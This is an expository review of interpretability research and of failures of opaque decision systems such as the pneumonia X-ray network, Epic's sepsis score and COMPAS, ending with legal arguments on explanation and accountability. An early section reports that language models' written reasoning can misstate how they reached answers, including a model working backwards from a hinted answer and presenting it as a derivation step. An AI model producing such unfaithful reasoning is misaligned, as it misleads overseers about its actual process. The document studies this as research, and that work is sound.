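Reasoning can contribute to an answer without showing the reader which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step by restarting the model from just before and just after it. They let the model finish about 50 times from each point and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is the difference between the two probabilities:

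$$A(s,a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

In one geometry problem, a sentence suggesting an error in the problem set-up had no effect. A very similar sentence, suggesting an error in the coordinates of one point, raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to make a sign error. In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

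Language models that read the reasoning were poor at finding these steps. The best ready-made judge scored one-ninth of the estimated maximum, which allows for measurement noise. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on incorrect solutions, but only 10–20% on correct ones. The experiment used small models and mostly mathematical problems, and it didn't test human readers, who might do better.

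Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint experiment about moral disputes. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, as if the answer was already set before the reasoning began. However, a logically necessary step can still score zero if the model would almost always have written something equivalent.

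Looking inside the network can show more directly that a model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the usual method of adding the digits and carrying the one. According to Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output, to show that the network had also used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. In a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, they found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which it then presented as a step in the derivation. Attribution graphs can thus show how the model reached a particular answer, whereas a hint experiment shows only that the hint changed the answer.

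### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think that a network represents more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept a direction, meaning a characteristic pattern across many entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these patterns. It learns to rebuild each list $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns $d_j$:

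$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The number $z_j$ is the strength of pattern $j$, and $b$ is a constant. The first part of the training objective penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers then label each pattern, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. A typical autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 possible features.

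If a feature represents baseball, strengthening it should make the model write about baseball. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, autoencoders did worse at this than simple alternatives, and much worse than asking the model in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled features with the topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a suitable strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights, but still did worse than prompting.

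Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to show that a feature has the right meaning, but not if someone just wants text about baseball. Their procedure kept only the best matches between features and labels, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature in the dictionary.

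*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores show that an autoencoder has found real features. The first test used artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

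They then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, but fixed some parts of the autoencoders at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. This resembles the weight test for saliency maps, but randomizes parts of the explanation method instead of the model under study.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
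| Automatic score for how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. They don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, because the baselines also learned. Only some of the baselines' parts were random, and one version allowed each pattern to move up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues propose that researchers run these baselines alongside every new autoencoder.

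### Three standards for claims about mechanisms

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that developers could use explanations of internal mechanisms, alongside benchmark scores, to evaluate models if the explanations met three standards. An explanation must be falsifiable, as Leavitt and Morcos also demanded, so that a failed test can rule it out before anyone uses it to repair a model. It must be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on new kinds of data. It must also predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

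One example is a model that translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor", but all the doctors in their data are men. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they lead to different predictions about sentences in which the doctor is a woman, so testing the model on such sentences could show which is right.

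Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards. Two are new to this report. Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, then base their output on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
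| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Lee and colleagues argue for them in most detail for sparse autoencoders. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. For instance, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. A developer who relied on that feature to control refusals could not have foreseen this from the chat data.

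*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how a claim can pass several standard tests and fail a stricter one. The paper examines claims about attention heads, which move information between words. In one model, Qwen, removing a group of five heads damaged its ability to add and subtract clock times. Probes could read information about the task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activity repaired 82% of the damage. These results might suggest that this head signals which operation to perform.

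Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, as that account predicts. But copying activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it even more, by 1.338. The head was apparently carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Across all the tests, which covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, no head transferred a computation cleanly. Quirke cautions that other components might do so, because the control experiments didn't establish that the method would detect every such signal.

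### Single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study in which autoencoder features were more specific than individual neurons. This could hold even if most neurons are fairly specific, since a neuron may have one main role and several minor ones. The result also depends on whether researchers count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If the two have different meanings, the neuron looks mixed only when they are counted together.

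Studies of neurons are easier to reproduce than studies of autoencoder features, because neurons are parts of the model itself. Two teams that study the same model start with the same neurons, but two autoencoders can produce different dictionaries of features. Someone still has to label each neuron and test the label on new data. Even correct labels for every neuron would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

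### Where internal methods have worked

The clearest successes are on narrow tasks where people could check the result. Lee and colleagues describe a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays whose predictions of osteoarthritis improved significantly after experts corrected its concepts. This model was interpretable by design, and its concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. For language models, they cite Sieve, which used autoencoder features to control a model's use of regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when it wrote code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists this and the study of models that predict human preferences among the few applications where autoencoders seemed to be the best available method.

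In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also list contributions to steering models, auditing them, and detecting false statements they make up. They argue that hospitals and other cautious users still can't tell which findings to trust. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

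Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit ordinary papers. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a random baseline, reporting cases where it fails, and confirming correlations by intervening in the network. Auditors could also trace which experiments and assumptions a claim depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also calls for standardised evaluation and proposes a common protocol with five dimensions.

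Shared guidelines could make results easier to compare, but they could also lead researchers to optimise for passing the checks. Autoencoder researchers similarly optimised scores that partly random autoencoders can nearly match. Lan and colleagues therefore want the guidelines to set minimum requirements and remain open to revision, and they warn that completing a checklist does not prove a claim is correct.

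## Opaque models that failed in medicine, justice and public services

Critics often cite failures of black-box models, but these failures had different causes. Some models were too complicated to follow, some were secret, and others had not been properly tested where they were used. One accurately predicted the wrong thing. An explanation would have exposed some of these faults but made little difference to others. For example, readable rules revealed that a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk.

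### An X-ray network that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It was a research model that no hospital used to treat patients. The team had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

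Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so it helped a great deal to know where an image came from. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that come from the NIH. The rule ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and it has to guess if both come from the same place. Its AUC is therefore

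$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the full dataset, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.799, which gives 0.857 for a rule that uses only the hospital. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images, and a network that analyzed the X-rays scored only 0.07 higher. Within a single hospital, where the rule is useless, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

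The team checked whether the network used signs of the hospital by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it did at others. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

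A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The researchers learned only by going through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

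A heat map can point to a token, but it is much less useful for faint differences in image processing across the whole picture. Testing at a third site was a more direct way to find the problem. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, and networks trained at just one of the other two sources did about as well in Indiana as on data from their own source. But developers still often test X-ray models only on data from the source they trained on, according to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, and *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* notes that strong internal results often don't carry over to other hospitals.

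External tests can miss shortcuts too. Zech and colleagues warn that a network for detecting a collapsed lung may learn to recognise the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network could pass tests at many sites and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A heat map centred on the tube would help reveal this shortcut if a doctor looked at it.

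### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Epic, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, also supplies a score that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score's formula was proprietary. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the score on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

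At the alert threshold studied, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases or raise it to reduce false alarms, but neither change affects the AUC.

The main fault was that hospitals relied on the score without good independent evidence that it worked for their patients. Secrecy made it harder to judge in advance whether the score would suit a given hospital, but the Michigan team could still test it using only the scores and the patients' outcomes. Explaining each alert would not have revealed the biggest problem, which was the patients the score missed, because they triggered no alert.

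### A health-risk score that predicted cost

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did this well for both Black and white patients.

Cost is a poor measure of medical need when some people get less care than others. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has bills of $10,000 a year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, has bills of $8,000. An accurate model of cost gives the second patient a lower score. Obermeyer and colleagues found in the records that Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had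 an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race as an input. A faithful feature attribution would have listed inputs such as past bills and diagnoses, which look like sensible signs of need, so a doctor reading it would probably have approved. A single sentence saying that the model predicted cost would have been more useful. The team found the fault by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted health as well as cost, reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

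### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The best-known dispute over an opaque model concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's secret score for predicting reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black people. The evidence comes from two quite different analyses in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

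One compares scores with what happened afterwards. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people whom the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. These are the results for the Black and white defendants among 7,214 people with two years of follow-up:

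| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows, where the mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, pointing to the kind of comparison in the last row, where a higher-risk score means roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica replied that things look very different to people the score wrongly classifies as future criminals.

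Arithmetic links the rows. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of its higher-risk people who reoffend, and $m$ the share of its reoffenders with a low score. The share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Suppose COMPAS had performed equally on the other two measures, with $v$ at 63% and $m$ at 28% for both groups. Because white defendants reoffended at a lower rate, 27% of white non-reoffenders would have had a higher-risk score, compared with 45% of Black non-reoffenders. An imperfect score can't make all three measures equal for groups that reoffend at different rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right about what they had measured.

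Publishing the formula would not have settled this dispute, because people who fully understand a model can still disagree about which errors matter most. The data were also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing the dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the last row of the table but barely affects the two middle rows, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

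### What ProPublica's regression could show

ProPublica also tried to find out what drove the scores. It fitted a logistic regression that used race, age, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether they would get a higher-risk score. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get one.

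This regression is a surrogate model, so it can match COMPAS's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in ProPublica's case. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a regression may give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica used "a linear term for age", when COMPAS seems to depend on age in a nonlinear way. ProPublica's published table actually divides people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The objection still applies, though, because the groups are broad. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of the general score, the contribution of age falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, but the regression doesn't distinguish ages within that range. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so the weight on race may include part of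 the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Including race barely reduced the typical error, from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted trees. They suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. This also falls short of proof, because they had none of the answers to the questionnaire's 12 items on work and education or its 10 on drug use, and their models left much of the score unexplained. Some of the missing questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, could act as proxies for social class.

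*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other critics, goes further and concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias. That seems right about the regression as an account of how COMPAS works, but not about the error rates, which compare scores with outcomes and require no assumption about the formula. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would look just as unfair by that standard. This shows that the gap in error rates can arise without any use of race, though a wrongly high score still harms the defendant.

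The argument about age could have been settled in minutes if the formula had been public. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which age has a single weight. When Rudin and colleagues showed that the data didn't fit it, the company replied that the equation was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this reply as a sign that age may indeed enter the model nonlinearly. They added that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

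### Typing errors in a secret score

Staff enter most of the information for COMPAS by hand. Rudin points out that the questionnaire has more than 130 items, so even a low rate of mistakes affects many people. If each item has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Many answers are not used in the risk score, so it doesn't follow that 73% of scores are wrong. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) states that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs, such as treatment. The company was answering *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which had criticised COMPAS for collecting many features to little benefit. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at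 most 26 of the items. The figures of six inputs and 26 items may be compatible, since some inputs are subscales that combine several answers.

| Number of items that count | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |

For the violence score, 23% is the more relevant figure. The 1% error rate is an assumption, and real errors may be concentrated in fewer forms, for example when a clerk opens the wrong person's file. A small error may also leave the final score unchanged.

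Some errors have mattered. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a miscalculated COMPAS score, and he noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards. He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the wrong answer had affected the score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people must be able to see the scoring as well as the inputs. But a weaker remedy might have been enough for Rodríguez. If the company behind COMPAS had rerun the model with the corrected answer, he would have had his evidence without the company revealing its formula.

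Rudin and colleagues also found people in Broward County who had long or serious criminal histories but received the lowest possible score. They suspect that some inputs were wrong or missing, but outsiders cannot check. Data-entry errors also occur in open systems. In California, someone left part of a defendant's criminal history out of a simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release. Such mistakes are easier to find in an open system if someone checks.

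### The Loomis ruling

In 2016 Eric Loomis asked a court to decide whether the secrecy of COMPAS made his sentence unlawful. Wisconsin had charged him over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

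Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score without knowing how COMPAS weighed its factors. He also objected that it relied on data about groups and took account of gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments. It accepted that the scores don't show how the program uses its information. But Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of earlier arrests, and could present other evidence that the scores were wrong.

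The court did restrict how judges may use the score. It may not decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise an offender. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to carry written warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the score weighs its factors.
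- The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- It uses a national comparison group, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two of these warnings concern validation and purpose, and would apply equally to a published formula. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same service found that the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not. The court said it was in no position to judge this research.

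Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, neither Loomis nor the state could establish how it used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court ruled without finding out which was true, reasoning that using gender made the score more accurate.

Rodríguez's case weakens the answer about checking the inputs, since a defendant who finds an error still can't show its effect. Rudin and colleagues also endorse the law professor Brandon Garrett's criticism that the court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, even though a judge understands a secret score no better than the defence does. For instance, COMPAS leaves out the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, which would prevent them from adjusting for it properly.

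Loomis's sentence is poor evidence that COMPAS did harm. When the trial judge refused him a new sentencing hearing, the judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can test that statement, but the higher court accepted it and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

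### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

Houston's school district used software from SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, by comparing those results with what the pupils' earlier scores predicted. The district used these estimates in decisions about dismissing teachers. SAS treated its program as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the teachers' scores.

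The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial. He held that teachers might have been denied due process because they lacked the data and algorithms needed to verify their scores. He dismissed the other constitutional claims, including one that the system was irrational. In a settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

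The court was concerned that errors from data entry or faulty code could go unnoticed, though it never found that any particular score was wrong. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because every teacher's result depended on the others and a new calculation might change them all. Rerunning the model for one person, which might have helped Rodríguez, was therefore much harder in Houston. A short explanation of each score would not have been enough unless an independent expert could also repeat the whole calculation.

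### Recent lawsuits over insurance and hiring

Newer cases have reached the courts, but the rulings described here concern only whether claims may proceed. In a case against UnitedHealth, families allege that the insurer used a model called nH Predict to cut short older patients' coverage for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

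The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if both figures are correct, the reversal rate isn't the model's error rate, because patients who appeal probably have unusually strong cases. An audit of a random sample of denials would be much better evidence and wouldn't require access to the formula.

In the other case, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from the company Workday discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring a collective age discrimination claim, but did not find that the software had discriminated. An applicant who receives only a rejection can't tell whether a model, an employer's own rule or a recruiter was responsible, so even showing that a model made the decision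 requires access to records.

### The cases by cause

| Main cause | Case | What revealed the problem | Whether an explanation would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor validation of a complicated model | X-ray network | Tests at another site and altered training sets | Partly: a heat map could show the token but not the scanner's fainter traces |
| Poor validation of a secret model | Epic sepsis score | A hospital's test on its own records | Hardly, since missed patients triggered no alert |
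| Badly chosen target | Health-risk score | Comparison with patients' illnesses | Only if it stated that the model predicted cost |
| Conflicting aims | COMPAS error rates by race | Comparison with later arrests | No, people had to choose which errors mattered |
| Secrecy and a data-entry error | Rodríguez's parole | He checked his form | Yes, a new score from the corrected answer |
| Secrecy | Loomis's sentence | No error established | It could have settled how the score used gender |
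| Secrecy and scores that depended on one another | Houston teachers | No particular error established | Only with enough access to repeat the calculation |
| Not established | UnitedHealth and Workday | Allegations in court | Unknown until the facts come out |

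## The argument that explanation supports accountability

Glenn Rodríguez needed a way to show that one wrong answer had affected his COMPAS score. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that people should be able to get reasons from an AI system much as they can from a human official. Critics reply that a company's account of its own decision is poor evidence against that company, and that records and independent tests would do more to hold it to account.

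### The argument in four steps

1. A decision-maker owes people reasons when the decision affects someone else, when it would be useful to know whether it was wrong, and when there is cause to suspect that it was.
2. A useful reason answers at least one of three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases came out differently.
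3. AI systems can generally answer these questions without their owners disclosing the code.
4. A lower standard for AI would let people avoid scrutiny by handing their decisions to a machine, while a higher one would make developers pay for explanations that nobody demands of humans.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems should, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans.

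The conditions in step 1 match ordinary practice. Investors may owe an explanation when they lose a client's money, but not when they lose their own. A casino can't demand that a winning gambler explain a bet, because it has no claim to the money and nothing to learn. A strange input may be cause for suspicion, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. So may a strange outcome, as when a driverless car leaves an empty road, or a decision-maker's chance to profit at other people's expense.

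Requiring grounds for suspicion is a weak point, because people often can't see any. Someone who applies for a loan sees one decision and no similar cases to compare it with. Patients who were passed over because of the health-risk score had no reason to think it was predicting cost. Distrust of the decision-maker's motives could count as grounds, but most lenders and insurers can profit from their decisions, so people could then demand reasons for almost every refusal. That may be right for loans, but it would be much more expensive than explaining decisions only in occasional disputes.

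### Human reasons as a standard

Doshi-Velez and colleagues admit that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their own decisions afterwards, citing a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson. Requirements to explain decisions also vary a great deal. US judges must explain a criminal sentence, but juries need not explain a verdict, partly because having to answer to the public might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong decisions. So a "similar standard" might be quite low for some decisions.

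In some ways, a machine's decision can be easier to examine than a person's. A developer can rerun a model with only the defendant's race changed, but nobody can repeat a sentencing hearing that way with a judge who has no memory of the first. The rerun requires the original inputs and the right version of the model, so someone must have kept both. However, doctors can usually reconstruct their reasons if a patient sues, whereas an AI system's reasons can be reconstructed only if its designers planned for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that AI systems feel no social pressure, so the law need not shield them from explaining their decisions as it shields juries.

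That comparison leaves out the company that runs the system, which has commercial and legal incentives to prefer some explanations to others. It also leaves out the questions people can ask after a human gives a reason. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker, while an algorithm gives no testimony. Much of the value of unreliable human reasons comes from this questioning, so a comparable standard for AI would have to allow it too.

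### Answering without disclosing the code

Nobody expects officials to describe the signals in their neurons, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a description of every step in a computer is equally unnecessary. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, someone can resubmit the application with only the race changed. They propose building a separate explanation system, which produces a simple rule $e_x$ for each case $x$. The rule is faithful if it agrees with the model $f$ on that case and on small changes to it:

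$$e_x(x') = f(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ close to } x$$

The lender in the first section refused an applicant who had a low income and a past default. The rule "this lender refuses anyone with a past default" correctly predicts the decision for that applicant and for the same person without the default. But it wrongly predicts a refusal for the same person with a higher income, who would have got the loan. An outsider could discover this by running the model three times. Regulators could therefore measure how often a company's explanations are faithful. They could also require explanations in a set share of cases and allow more complicated logic in the rest.

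How much we can learn from such a rule depends on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all we know about a model is that its output varies smoothly. Counterfactuals become informative if we also know that the output can't change faster than a certain rate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that developers train models to have fairly simple decision boundaries. A lender that relies on this assumption should have to show that it holds for its own model.

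Changing the race on an application doesn't reveal whether race affects the decision if the model never receives race but infers it from something else, such as shopping habits. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that companies have to collect sensitive data to check for such proxies, under rules that stop staff from using the data for anything else. Photographs are harder to test, because a check for gender bias would need a second face that differs only in gender. Developers also need to know in advance which factors people will ask about. If a lawsuit concerns age and nobody recorded age, no one can tell which features served as proxies for it, although a court might draw an inference against the company.

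A company can keep its code secret and still answer questions about a decision, but only if it stores a lot of other information and lets someone test the model.

### What counterfactuals assume

Wachter and colleagues point out that one can state a counterfactual without knowing what causes what, because it describes only how the model would respond. This makes counterfactuals easy to produce, but it can also make them bad advice.

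Suppose a lender gives 1 point for each $1,000 of income and 6 points for each year in the current job, and requires 58 points for a loan. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two years in the job scores 52. The lender truthfully says that another $6,000 of income would have been enough.

| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies now | $40,000 | 2 | 52 | Refused |
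| Moves to a better-paid job | $50,000 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| Waits six months and gets a raise | $43,000 | 2.5 | 58 | Approved |

The new job raises the applicant's income by more than the lender asked for, but it resets their time in the job, which the lender never mentioned. The raise is enough, although it is only half of what the lender asked for.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use a similar case to show that a change in a feature may not match anything a person can do. They identify three more assumptions:

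- **Features share a common scale.** Another year in the job would also have been enough, so someone has to decide whether that is a smaller change than $6,000. Researchers usually compare how much each feature varies in the training data. If this makes a year equal to $5,000, the year is the smaller change, and if it makes a year equal to $10,000, the income is. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for this applicant.
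- **The decision is separate from the rest of a person's life.** An applicant who needs better health insurance may have to change jobs whatever the lender advises.
- **The model is stable, consistent and has two outcomes.** Lenders retrain their models, so the target may move. A model may prefer people with two to four years in a job to those with five, so someone who overshoots does worse. And advice on how to get a loan at a high interest rate may not help someone who wants a low one.

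A lender could deal with retraining by treating the counterfactual as a promise, as Wachter and colleagues have proposed. The other problems are harder. To give advice that suits each applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy. It could instead let applicants explore many changes themselves, but outsiders might then learn enough to reconstruct the model.

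Counterfactuals are least useful to someone who wants to contest a refusal. A lender that looks for easy changes will pass over race and other traits that nobody can change, even when the decision largely depended on them. Rudin's suggestion that lenders show the easiest change therefore suits applicants who plan to apply again, but not those who suspect discrimination.

Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. At present, a lender could base its advice on a target interest rate chosen for its own profit.

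### Explanations from an opponent

A lender's freedom to choose among explanations matters more when the applicant may use the explanation against the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these disputes with cooperative work, such as a company and doctors improving a tool to detect skin cancer. People who share a goal benefit from comparing several explanations, but a bank accused of discrimination has no incentive to choose one that supports the accusation.

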